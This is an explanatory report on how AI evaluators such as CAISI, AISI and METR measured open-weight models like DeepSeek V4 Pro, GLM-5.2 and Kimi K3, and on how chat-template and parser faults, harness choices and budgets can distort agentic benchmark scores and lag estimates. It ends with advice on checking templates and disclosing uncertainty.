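### How CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. Two months later, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, also from a Chinese developer, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

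CAISI ran both models on its own cloud servers. This avoided the differences between commercial hosts described earlier for K2 and gpt-oss, but CAISI's staff had to get the format right themselves. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same comparisons, CAISI used the companies' cloud services, which apply the template for the customer, so almost all the risk of a wrong template fell on the open-weight models.

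CAISI says that for both models it followed the developer's recommendations on context length, maximum output, sampling, the system prompt, preserving internal reasoning and maximum thinking. Of these, preserving reasoning matters most for an agent. CAISI does not name its serving stack, template or parser. DeepSeek had released V4 Pro's format only as Python code, so CAISI must have used either that code or someone's version of it, but does not say which.

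The agent was the standard ReAct agent in Inspect, a program for running evaluations. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and calling a tool until it finishes or runs out of budget. CAISI set the budgets in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input counts the whole history again at every step. If an agent takes 100 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens of its own output and 2,000 from a tool, the run uses roughly 450,000 weighted tokens, about two-thirds of them for rereading earlier steps. That is nearly all of the 500,000 that CAISI allowed for each SWE-bench Verified task. The budget was one million for PortBench, in which the agent rewrites a command-line program in another language, and for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges.

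Under this formula, a wasted turn late in a run uses many weighted tokens. At step 100 in the example, repeating a failed call would use about 6,000 weighted tokens for rereading and 1,000 for output. An agent that recovered from every format failure could still run out of budget because of them.

### Checking the set-up with science questions

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-written multiple-choice science questions, to rule out configuration errors. It also reproduced Z.ai's result for GLM-5.2 on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, both for that reason and to confirm that the lower-precision weights it was using did little harm to performance.

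These checks can catch serious problems. Damaged weights or badly wrong sampling settings would lower both scores. A mathematics test is also a good way to notice that thinking mode is turned off, as DeepSeek's own scores for V4 Pro in the two modes showed.

But a GPQA prompt usually contains one question, and the model gives one reply. The prompt has no tool definitions, so a template that left them out would produce the same prompt as a correct one. The reply has no tool calls for a parser to miss. There are also no earlier turns in which the template could lose a call, swap two results or drop the model's reasoning, so a GPQA test would not have caught the fault in Kimi K2's launch template, which omitted every past tool call.

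The check is also too coarse to detect small faults that matter in long runs. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond scores have a standard error of about two points. A fault that ruined one reply in 100 would lower a score of 90% to about 89%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. In a run of 50 tool calls, the same fault would occur at least once 39% of the time. CAISI does not say how close a match had to be to pass.

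An agentic result can also serve as a check, but CAISI would have had trouble interpreting a score below the developer's. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, scaffolding and token budget.

CAISI measured 73.6% for V4 Pro on that benchmark, exactly the score DeepSeek reported with thinking off. The match is probably a coincidence, not a sign that CAISI ran the model with thinking off. CAISI says it used maximum thinking, and V4 Pro scored 96–97% on CAISI's mathematics tests, which would be very unlikely with thinking off. The 73.6% has a standard error of 2.8 points, so it is consistent with scores from about 68% to 79%.

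In CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 42% that the AWS researchers measured for gpt-oss-120b before they repaired their handling of its format. However, CAISI's table does not give the model's size or reasoning effort, and GPT-5 scored only 63.0% in the same set-up. The similarity is a reason to ask CAISI about the set-up, but it is not evidence of what caused the gpt-oss score.

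### Z.ai's mathematics prompt

CAISI reports one formatting choice that changed GLM-5.2's scores. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai had published with the model. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. CAISI found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

This shows that a capable model can lose several points because of how an evaluator asks for the answer, even on single questions. It is not evidence about the template, because the instruction was an ordinary part of the prompt. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME 2025, third among the five models in CAISI's table. A loss of 5–10% would have put it last, below two models that scored 97.1%.

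One of those two was V4 Pro. Its mathematics scores match those in CAISI's May report, which predates GLM-5.2, so CAISI presumably did not rerun V4 Pro with Z.ai's prompt. That prompt might not have improved V4 Pro's scores, but the comparison is still between GLM-5.2 with a prompt its developer chose and V4 Pro with what was probably a different one.

### Kimi K3 before the weights were public

The UK and US institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before the planned release of its weights. The faulty Jinja port described earlier appeared only after the weights were released, so it cannot have affected these results. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) do not say who hosted the model. If Moonshot did, its servers would have applied the chat format.

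They say they ran only a selection of tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3’s hosting setup", but don't explain what those specifics were. A hosting problem could involve anything from speed limits to data security, so the phrase doesn't amount to an admission of a template problem.

One test was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The other was The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise.

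| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Not given in the text |
| Flaws that led to full control of code execution | 0 of 41 | Not given in the text | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

According to the joint assessment, the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability has a wider confidence interval than the other models' estimates because it rests on ExploitBench alone. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives K3's "overall score" as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for unnamed US models, but 32.2% is also K3's score on ExploitBench.

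The interval also reflects only the limited number of tasks, not differences in how evaluators run a model. GLM-5.2's results suggest that those differences can affect scores. The model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier report, with a standard error of 0.9, and 24% in the joint assessment. The institutes do not explain the difference, which is nearly three times that standard error.

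An August 2026 article in Just Security on US policy towards Chinese AI praised the K3 assessment as proof that governments can test new models and publish the results within days. Its author, who had led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalled that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the results stayed inside the government for months. Faster publication would be useful, but evaluators who test a model in the first days after its release are also the most likely to get an early chat template with uncorrected faults, like Kimi K2's.

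### One workday per model

An evaluator can also underestimate a model by spending too little time on elicitation, the work of finding out how to get a model to perform well. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, disclosed in its June 2025 evaluation of four DeepSeek and two Qwen models that it had spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each, less than for some earlier models. It said the models might perform much better with other agent programs.

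METR ran each model eight times on 131 tasks, using its own agent program with slight changes for each model. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other companies' servers, so the hosts' templates and parsers were part of what it tested. Unreliable service from the host made it hard to give a larger token budget to Qwen2.5-72B, the one model that METR thought might have benefited substantially.

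METR used another AI model to look for cheating in the runs, then read the transcripts it flagged as most suspicious. This review could have found a format failure by chance, but the model would have been unlikely to flag a run in which the agent stalled early.

AISI made a similar admission a year later in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which covers GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. It said its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do because it made no special effort to optimize for them. AISI also did not run the models through their developers' own services.

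AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. It cautions that this pattern cannot show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A format fault that appeared only in long histories could produce the same pattern, though AISI reports no sign of one.

### What the scores rule out

V4 Pro could not have scored 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified if a parser had missed most of its tool calls. If each task took 50 calls and every missed call ended the run, the parser could have missed at most about 0.6% of calls, even if the model would otherwise have solved every task. The limit would be higher if the agent could recover from a missed call.

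Two results from the hacking tests would also be unlikely on a server that regularly lost tool calls. CAISI counted how many messages GLM-5.2 completed on ten ExploitBench tasks before refusing to make further tool calls, up to a maximum of 300, and the model never refused. K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts.

The pattern of V4 Pro's results is also evidence that the tool format doesn't account for its whole deficit. CAISI gave these scores in May and lists agent budgets only for the last three benchmarks.

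| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro fell as far behind Opus 4.6 on the abstract puzzles as on PortBench, although the puzzles do not test tool use. CAISI points to a different explanation for DeepSeek's more flattering report. V4 Pro did worse on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which were not public. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it is unlikely to have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

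A subtler fault could still have lowered the scores by a few points. An agent can solve most of its tasks even if its history contains slightly wrong arguments or is missing some of its reasoning. To check for this, a reader would need the rendered prompts or at least the exact template and parser, and CAISI's reports include neither.

### From a wrong score to months of lag

Several evaluators convert scores into a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the same level. Their estimates for 2026 differ considerably.

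| Source | Models | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Five areas of ability |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months | Hacking tasks |
| Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models since January | 4 months on average | A combined index |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months | Another combined index |

For V4 Pro alone, estimates of the lag behind closed models range from two months, based on benchmarks DeepSeek chose, to eight months, according to CAISI. On AISI's short hacking tasks, V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. The estimate therefore varied by several months depending on the test, although none of the tests had known errors.

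CAISI's method can be used to estimate roughly how much an error would add. CAISI models the probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ as σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results together, then puts ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 points, similar to GPT-5 from eight months earlier, and the new GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The leading US models had therefore gained about 57 points a month.

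The fault AWS found with gpt-oss-120b lowered a score from 64.64% to 42%. A fault that large in V4 Pro's evaluation would divide its odds of success by about 2.5, which equals a drop of 161 points, or 2.8 months. CAISI gives equal weight to five areas, and only two of them, hacking and software engineering, used the agent, so the error in the overall estimate would be roughly two-fifths as large, a little over one month. An estimate based only on agentic hacking tasks would be off by the full 2.8 months.

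Converting score differences into months is less smooth when an evaluator looks up the first closed model with an equal or higher score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points and was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo had 323 points and was 177 days behind. A difference of 14 points, about 4%, corresponded to almost three months. Because the best closed score rises in jumps, a small error in a model's score might change the lag by a whole release cycle or not at all. Epoch AI reports an average gap of eight points on its own index and an average lag of four months, so a two-point error on that index would amount to about a month.

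Other settings can matter more than a template fault of this size. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that measured how long a hacking task a model can complete. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its token budget rose from two million to ten million. Lyptus estimates that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the gain from the larger budget matched about ten months of progress.

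A fault that lowered only the open models' scores would make the lag look longer than it is. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards, so defenders who relied on the inflated estimate would have less time than they expected. The estimate has reached a wide audience through articles such as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held, based on a comparison of an open model whose weights came out in November with a closed model from June.

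METR's published data show that a model's estimated lag can be uncertain even without a format fault. METR estimated that DeepSeek's R1-0528 could complete software tasks that take a person 31 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 64 minutes. By Raschka's method, the central estimate puts the model 174 days behind OpenAI's o1, and the confidence interval allows for lags from 42 to 342 days. If a format fault had halved the model's result, the true figure would be 62 minutes and the lag 42 days, which is the low end of that range.

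## How to test a doubtful template and report what remains unknown

Anyone running the model can check the format directly, while readers of a published evaluation can only infer from the scores whether it was right. It makes sense to start by comparing text, which needs no GPU and gives a definite answer. Comparing scores takes a lot of compute and leaves several explanations open.

### Start with the rendered text

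The first task is to find a reference encoder. A release without a Jinja template may still include an encoder, as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's did. The model card, the technical report and the code of serving programs are also worth searching. vLLM, for example, keeps its own copy of DeepSeek's V3.2 encoder.

If an encoder is available, the evaluator can compare its output with the template's byte by byte, as one user did for Kimi K3. The test conversations should include real messages captured from the harness, both from the first step and from late in a run. Invented conversations can miss what a harness sends. For example, the random conversations in the K3 test missed arguments in string form. Someone should also read a few of the rendered prompts in full, because a template that matches the encoder exactly will also omit anything the encoder omits.

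The parser needs its own test. The evaluator can render known tool calls with the encoder, give the assistant's part of the text to the parser, and check that the same names and arguments come back. This would catch a parser that drops the second of two calls, but not a model like Qwen2.5-Coder, which does not follow the format in its own template.

### Compare behavior with the developer's API

If there is no encoder, the developer's API is the next best reference, because its servers presumably use the right format. The evaluator sends the same requests to the API and to the local copy, then compares how often each calls a tool, which tools it picks and how long its replies are. Some requests should include earlier tool calls and results. Sending every request to the API twice shows how much two correct runs differ. With 200 requests, a drop from 60% to 50% in the share of replies that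 call a tool is about twice the standard error, so a test of this size will detect only large faults.

In a December 2025 newsletter article on why benchmark scores are hard to compare, Epoch AI noted that a developer's API often has weaker data security than other hosts, which can rule it out for private benchmarks. This is less of an obstacle for a template check, which can use requests that aren't from the private benchmark.

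The choice of interface can also make the reference misleading. According to the article, MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API implementation and the standard Chat Completions interface. A local copy could therefore match the Chat Completions results and still perform far below the model's best.

Other companies' servers are a worse reference. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and found differences between hosts for every model. Many of the errors were unrelated to templates. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, cut replies short or allowed less output than they advertised. Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the more established Qwen3.

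One fault in Epoch AI's test resembles Azure's earlier problem with gpt-oss. Amazon did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, and gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels. Comparing the length of replies at the lowest and highest settings is an easy way to check whether the setting reaches the model.

### Reproduce an agentic score

CAISI checked its set-ups against published scores on single questions. An evaluator should also reproduce an agentic score, preferably in the developer's harness, because a different harness can change the score even when everything works. Mavrin lists Devstral Small 2, a coding model, at 68% on SWE-bench Verified in its developer's harness and 56.4% in an open one. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score on the same benchmark by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

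If the developer's harness is private, running a second model with a verified template can help locate the problem. If the second model reaches its published score and the model with the doubtful template falls 20 points short of its own, the harness as a whole is unlikely to be the cause, though it may still suit one model better than the other.

The number of tasks limits how small a fault this check can find. For a model that solves 60% of tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 points with 100 tasks and ±4 with 500. A hundred tasks would reveal a fault as large as the one AWS found with gpt-oss-120b, but usually not a loss of five points. Question-answering tests have the same limitation. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, and when Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, the averages ranged from 74% to 80% with no statistically significant difference.

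### Read what the model wrote

The next step is to read the model's raw output before the parser changes it. A saved conversation is a poor substitute because it often contains only what the parser passed on.

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) illustrates how misleading such records can be. The study checks whether 47,828 shell commands from real coding sessions ran as the model had written them. Claude Code's shell tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Judgments based on the record of a run attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, although the software had caused more than half. These faults arose between the model's call and the program that ran it, so the figures do not measure template faults. But a reviewer could easily make the same mistake and blame the model for a lost call.

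The study also found that one fault can hide another. On one path, 55.1% of the failures appeared only after the researchers had repaired the first step. After repairing a template or parser, an evaluator therefore needs to read a new set of outputs.

A harness can make lost tool calls easier to find by recording different errors under different names. Mavrin's harness for gpt-oss has separate errors for a tool name that does not parse, an unknown argument, and a reply that contains neither a tool call nor a final answer. The last error is the one to search for first. A random sample of the remaining runs is also worth reading. If a sample of 60 contains no lost calls, probably fewer than about 5% of the remaining runs have one.

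Another model can read some of the transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses a four-level scale for problems with tool access. The third level covers clear failures that the agent worked around, which is useful because a successful run can also contain lost calls. However, the scale excludes attempts to use tools that the task does not require, so a reviewer might well have ignored gpt-oss-120b's 860 calls to `apply_patch`, which led Mavrin to the missing tool.

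Once the evaluator has found the mismatch, the repair may be fairly small. Li and colleagues estimated that supporting GLM-4-9B's tool calls in SGLang would take 100–150 lines of code plus changes to the template. They also named three other model families with the same risk, including IBM's Granite 3.1.

### Choose between guesses on separate tasks

If several templates remain plausible after these checks, the evaluator can try each on a small development set of tasks that will not count towards the final score.

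Choosing the template that scores best on the test itself would inflate the result. Suppose the model's true success rate is 50% with each of five templates. On 100 tasks, chance alone typically moves each score by about five points in either direction. The best of the five scores will average about 56%, so reporting only that score would overstate the model's success rate by about six points on average.

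For K equally good templates with true success rate p, each tested on n tasks, the expected best score is roughly

p + c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where c is 0.56 for two templates, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. This assumes that the scores vary independently. In practice, all the templates face the same tasks, so their scores partly rise and fall together and the inflation is smaller.

A development set removes this bias because the final score comes from tasks that were not used to choose the template. The evaluator may still pick the wrong template, because with 30 tasks the standard error of a 50% success rate is nine percentage points, too large to separate similar templates. The share of turns with a readable tool call is a more sensitive measure, since 30 runs of 20 turns provide 600 turns. Tang and Zheng showed that this share should be calculated for each run and then averaged,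 so that one long loop does not dominate the result.

The evaluator should first reject any template that drops or swaps part of the conversation, even if the model's calls are readable. K2's launch template, for example, left past calls out of the prompt, and the model could still have written readable new ones. The evaluator should then compare the remaining templates by readable calls, and use task success only when the difference is large.

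The template, the parser and the rule for repeating runs should then stay fixed for the main run. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sensibly never selects a higher-scoring rerun after a task fails, and it records infrastructure faults separately from task failures.

Epoch AI warns that customizing the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test and makes models hard to compare. Restoring the format a model learned in training is easier to justify than adjusting the instructions until the score rises, but the two can look similar when the template is a guess. Giving every model the same number of candidate templates and the same development tasks limits the advantage any one model can gain.

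### Three scores from the same 200 runs

Suppose that 40 of 200 runs still end in a format failure, while 90 succeed and 70 fail for other reasons. The evaluator can calculate three different scores, depending on what they assume would have happened in those 40 runs without the format failure.

| Calculation | Score | Assumption about the lost runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 200 | 45% | All would have failed |
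| 90 / 160 | 56% | They would have succeeded as often as the others |
| (90 + 40) / 200 | 65% | All would have succeeded |

All three scores follow from one formula. If a share r of the lost runs would have succeeded, the score with no runs lost would be (90 + 40r) / 200. The observed score uses r = 0 and the highest uses r = 1. Leaving out the lost runs has the same effect as setting r to 56%.

Zhu and colleagues adopted this kind of bound in AGIBenchmark for runs they could not score even after a rerun, but they had no such runs. Applying it to the 60 of Nemotron 3 Nano's 72 runs that ended in an unparsed tool call would have given bounds of 0% and 83%.

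The middle figure, 56%, is tempting because it looks like a fair compromise. It is biased if hard tasks lose more runs than easy ones, which is likely when hard tasks need more tool calls. In this example, half of the 200 runs are on easy tasks:

| Tasks | Runs | Lost | Succeeded | Failed otherwise | Success rate without lost runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 10 | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Hard | 100 | 30 | 18 | 52 | 26% |
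| All | 200 | 40 | 90 | 70 | 56% |

Leaving out the lost runs removes more hard tasks than easy ones. Weighting both groups equally, as in the planned test, would give a score of about 53%, the average of 80% and 26%. This correction still assumes that the lost runs in each group were no harder than the rest.

The bias can also go the other way. If the parser misses only the call that submits finished work, the lost runs are those that reached the point of submitting. Most of them might have succeeded, and the best estimate would be closer to 65%.

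Some studies would classify all 40 losses differently. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) excludes infrastructure failures from its scores and reports the share of planned runs it could score (2,062 of 2,073 in one set of experiments). But it counts invalid tool calls as agent failures. That is reasonable once someone has verified the template and parser, but before then a software fault can be counted against the model.

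### Why 65% is not a ceiling

The 65% figure covers only runs the evaluator knows were lost. A mismatch can also weaken runs that finish. The model may have worked without its earlier reasoning, or read one tool's result under another tool's name, and then failed in a way that looked like an ordinary mistake.

If 14 of the 70 other failures happened for this reason, a correct template could have produced up to 144 successes, or 72%. The evaluator cannot find those 14 by counting lost calls.

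K2's launch template is a more extreme case. Because the parser could still read new calls, an evaluator might have found no format failures and reported 14% as both the lower and upper bound on the airline tasks. K2 scored 50% with the repaired template.

### More runs reduce only the sampling error

The observed 45% also has a sampling margin of error. More runs reduce that margin but not the gap between 45% and 65%, because the added runs lose calls at the same rate. The last column of this table gives the range from the lower confidence limit for 45% to the upper limit for 65%, assuming independent runs.

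| Runs | Lost runs | Range from the lost runs | Range with 95% sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 45–65% | 38–72% |
| 800 | 160 | 45–65% | 42–68% |
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 45–65% | 44–66% |

After the first few hundred runs, the evaluator would learn far more by repairing the parser than by running the test again.

Statistical methods that separate sources of variation do not avoid this problem. A report from NIST, the US standards agency, AI 800-3, describes a method that estimates uncertainty more efficiently and estimates the difficulty of each question. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. It keeps the serving stack the same when it changes the harness. If that stack had a fault that affected one model in every harness, the analysis would attribute the loss to the model.

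To learn how much the template matters, the evaluator has to vary it and run each version more than once. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) makes this point about earlier comparisons of harnesses. In one group of tests, Claude Opus 4.7's scores differed by 7.2 points across three harnesses, but nobody had run any of the combinations more than once, so some or all of the difference could have been ordinary variation between runs.

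### A model disclosure

The evaluator in the 200-run example could publish the following record with the score. The development-set results are invented too.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Template source | Adapted by the evaluators from the developer's previous model; no reference encoder available |
| Template revision | Checksum of the template, with the file attached |
| Model files | Full commit hash of the repository |
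| Parser | Name, version and any changes |
| Serving stack | Program, exact version and launch command |
| Checks | 300 requests compared with the developer's API; no published agentic score reproduced |
| Format failures | 40 of 200 runs (20%) |
| Score | 45% observed (95% sampling interval 38–52%); 65% if every lost run had succeeded |
| Range across templates | 18–45% for three templates on 40 separate tasks |
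| Interpretation | "Subject to sampling error, 45% is a lower bound on the model's success rate on these tasks with the best available format." |

The record includes hashes and exact versions because a model's template and a serving program's handling of tools can both change while the model's name stays the same, as happened with Gemma 4's template.

The lower-bound claim follows because a model's ability with the best available format cannot be lower than its ability with the format tested. This reasoning fails if the successes came from leaked answers, or if the harness gave help, such as hints, that the stated conditions do not include. It also applies only to measures of success, not safety, because lost calls can make a model look safer than it is.

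A short disclosure is much better than none. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) states that its tool-calling test used a parser "matched to the call format of the chat template", which rules out one common mismatch. Li and colleagues reported that they could not run a version of gpt-oss-20b on their hardware, and that its absence from the results was not evidence for or against its ability.

### What benchmark papers disclose

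Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, audited eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older benchmarks without agents. They began the audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon reading and still could not tell which score to cite.

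Each paper received a score from 0 to 1 on each of five kinds of information. The average score was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the older papers.

| Information | Agent papers | Older papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |

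None of the eight agent papers fully described its harness. Excluding the harness category would slightly lower the agent papers' average, to about 0.36, although Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this category pulls the average down. Missing information about cost and failures accounts for more of the gap.

This audit is a pilot. One person scored the papers in a single pass, and several scores were close calls. The audit also covered the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the many later reports that use them, so its averages do not describe agent evaluations in general.

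AgentBench counts runs that ended because of an "Invalid Format" separately from runs that ended because of an invalid action or reached a limit. Readers can therefore see that formatting was a problem, but not whether the model or the parser caused it.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that harnesses write a standard record after every run, since they found omissions in the papers but no false statements. Their example has fields for the harness version, tools, inference engine and sampling settings, but none for the chat template or parser, so even a complete record could fail to reveal a template fault. Adding both fields would be easy because the serving software already has the information.

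Official guidance is still developing. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agentic evaluations from its best-practice document and refers readers to NIST's AI 800-2 and an example protocol from METR. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft of AI 800-2 until the end of March 2026.

### The case for one shared harness

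Disclosure helps readers interpret a score but does not make two scores comparable. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that comparisons between models should use one harness and one controlled environment. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools, but the surrounding prompts, memory handling and tool-call parsing would be the same for every model. Any later change to the rules would get a new version number.

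They compare this with testing aircraft wings in a wind tunnel, where engineers hold the air speed and temperature constant so that only the wing differs. In one of their examples, a model writes a tool call with a stray comma. A strict parser rejects the call and a permissive one repairs it, so the same output can fail in one harness and succeed in another.

A companion study tested how much a shared harness changes the results. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, moved seven benchmarks into a common framework and ran 15 models. These are some of the scores before and after the move:

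| Benchmark | Model | Original framework | Shared framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database tasks | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 40.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's 26.6-point gain on the database tasks seems to have come largely from fewer parsing failures. The original framework had the model write actions as plain text, while the shared framework used structured tool calls.

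The retail results call for caution because GPT-4o, the stronger model on most tests, scored about half as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo in the shared framework. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's wordier replies delayed its tool calls or caused formatting mismatches. If so, the framework itself introduced a format failure. The large drops for DeepSeek-V3.2 also need an explanation. Turning off its thinking mode lowered its τ²-bench score by only 3.1 points in DeepSeek's own test, so that mistake alone would not explain them.

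A shared harness should give every model the same messages, tools, budgets and retry rules, but convert the messages and tool definitions to text with a verified template for each model. Sending every model identical text would favor models trained on a similar format.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept either a fixed harness or a test that deliberately varies it. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by at most five. But they chose models with similar scores, while the harnesses ranged from a minimal one to one with self-checks and rollback. Some of the ranking changes they count depend on differences as small as half a point, which could easily be chance.

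*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), by contrast, compared three models on long research tasks and found the same ranking in all three sets of harnesses. The effect of a harness evidently depends on the models and tasks, so evaluators cannot apply a standard correction for it.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of a model's outputs that parse without help from the harness. This share would be useful to report with any agentic score, though a mismatched parser can lower it.

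### Models that work in only one format

Someone might object that this effort is too generous. If a model works only with one exact format that most software gets wrong, it is less useful in practice and perhaps deserves its low score.

The objection is right about performance as deployed. A company choosing a model for its existing software wants to know how well the two work together, including any lost calls. In that case, the evaluator should test the software people use, with its default settings, and name the version. Epoch AI did something similar when it compared hosts, and counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers. For its ordinary benchmark results, it tries to remove such errors before publishing.

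A safety evaluation is usually meant to measure what a model could do for someone who sets it up properly. Users of an open-weight model can replace the template or write a new parser, and once one of them publishes a repair, everyone else can copy it. A low score caused by a wrong template would then underestimate the risk, and it could go out of date within hours without any change to the weights.

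Zhang and colleagues respond similarly to the claim that the harness is part of the agent. They agree that this is true in deployment, but argue that a ranking of models has to separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

A more serious version of the objection is that some models depend heavily on particular tool names or descriptions even when the chat template is correct. Users cannot fix this once for everyone, because each application has different tools. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) reviews evidence that further training on records of agents at work can increase this dependence, and proposes training on several interfaces to reduce it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which models trained on one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while base models varied far less.

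This kind of dependence is a weakness, but a model that has it can still perform well. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, the largest difference between harnesses for any model in the comparison. GLM-5.1's scores differed by less than one point. Seeing both of Claude's scores would help a buyer more than seeing their average, which would conceal both the high score and the gap.

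An evaluator with enough time can report two scores, one with a verified template and a well-matched harness and one with common default software. The difference between them is an estimate of how much performance users lose by accepting the defaults. An evaluator with time for only one should choose based on the purpose of the evaluation. A risk assessment should not present a low default score as the limit of what the model can do.
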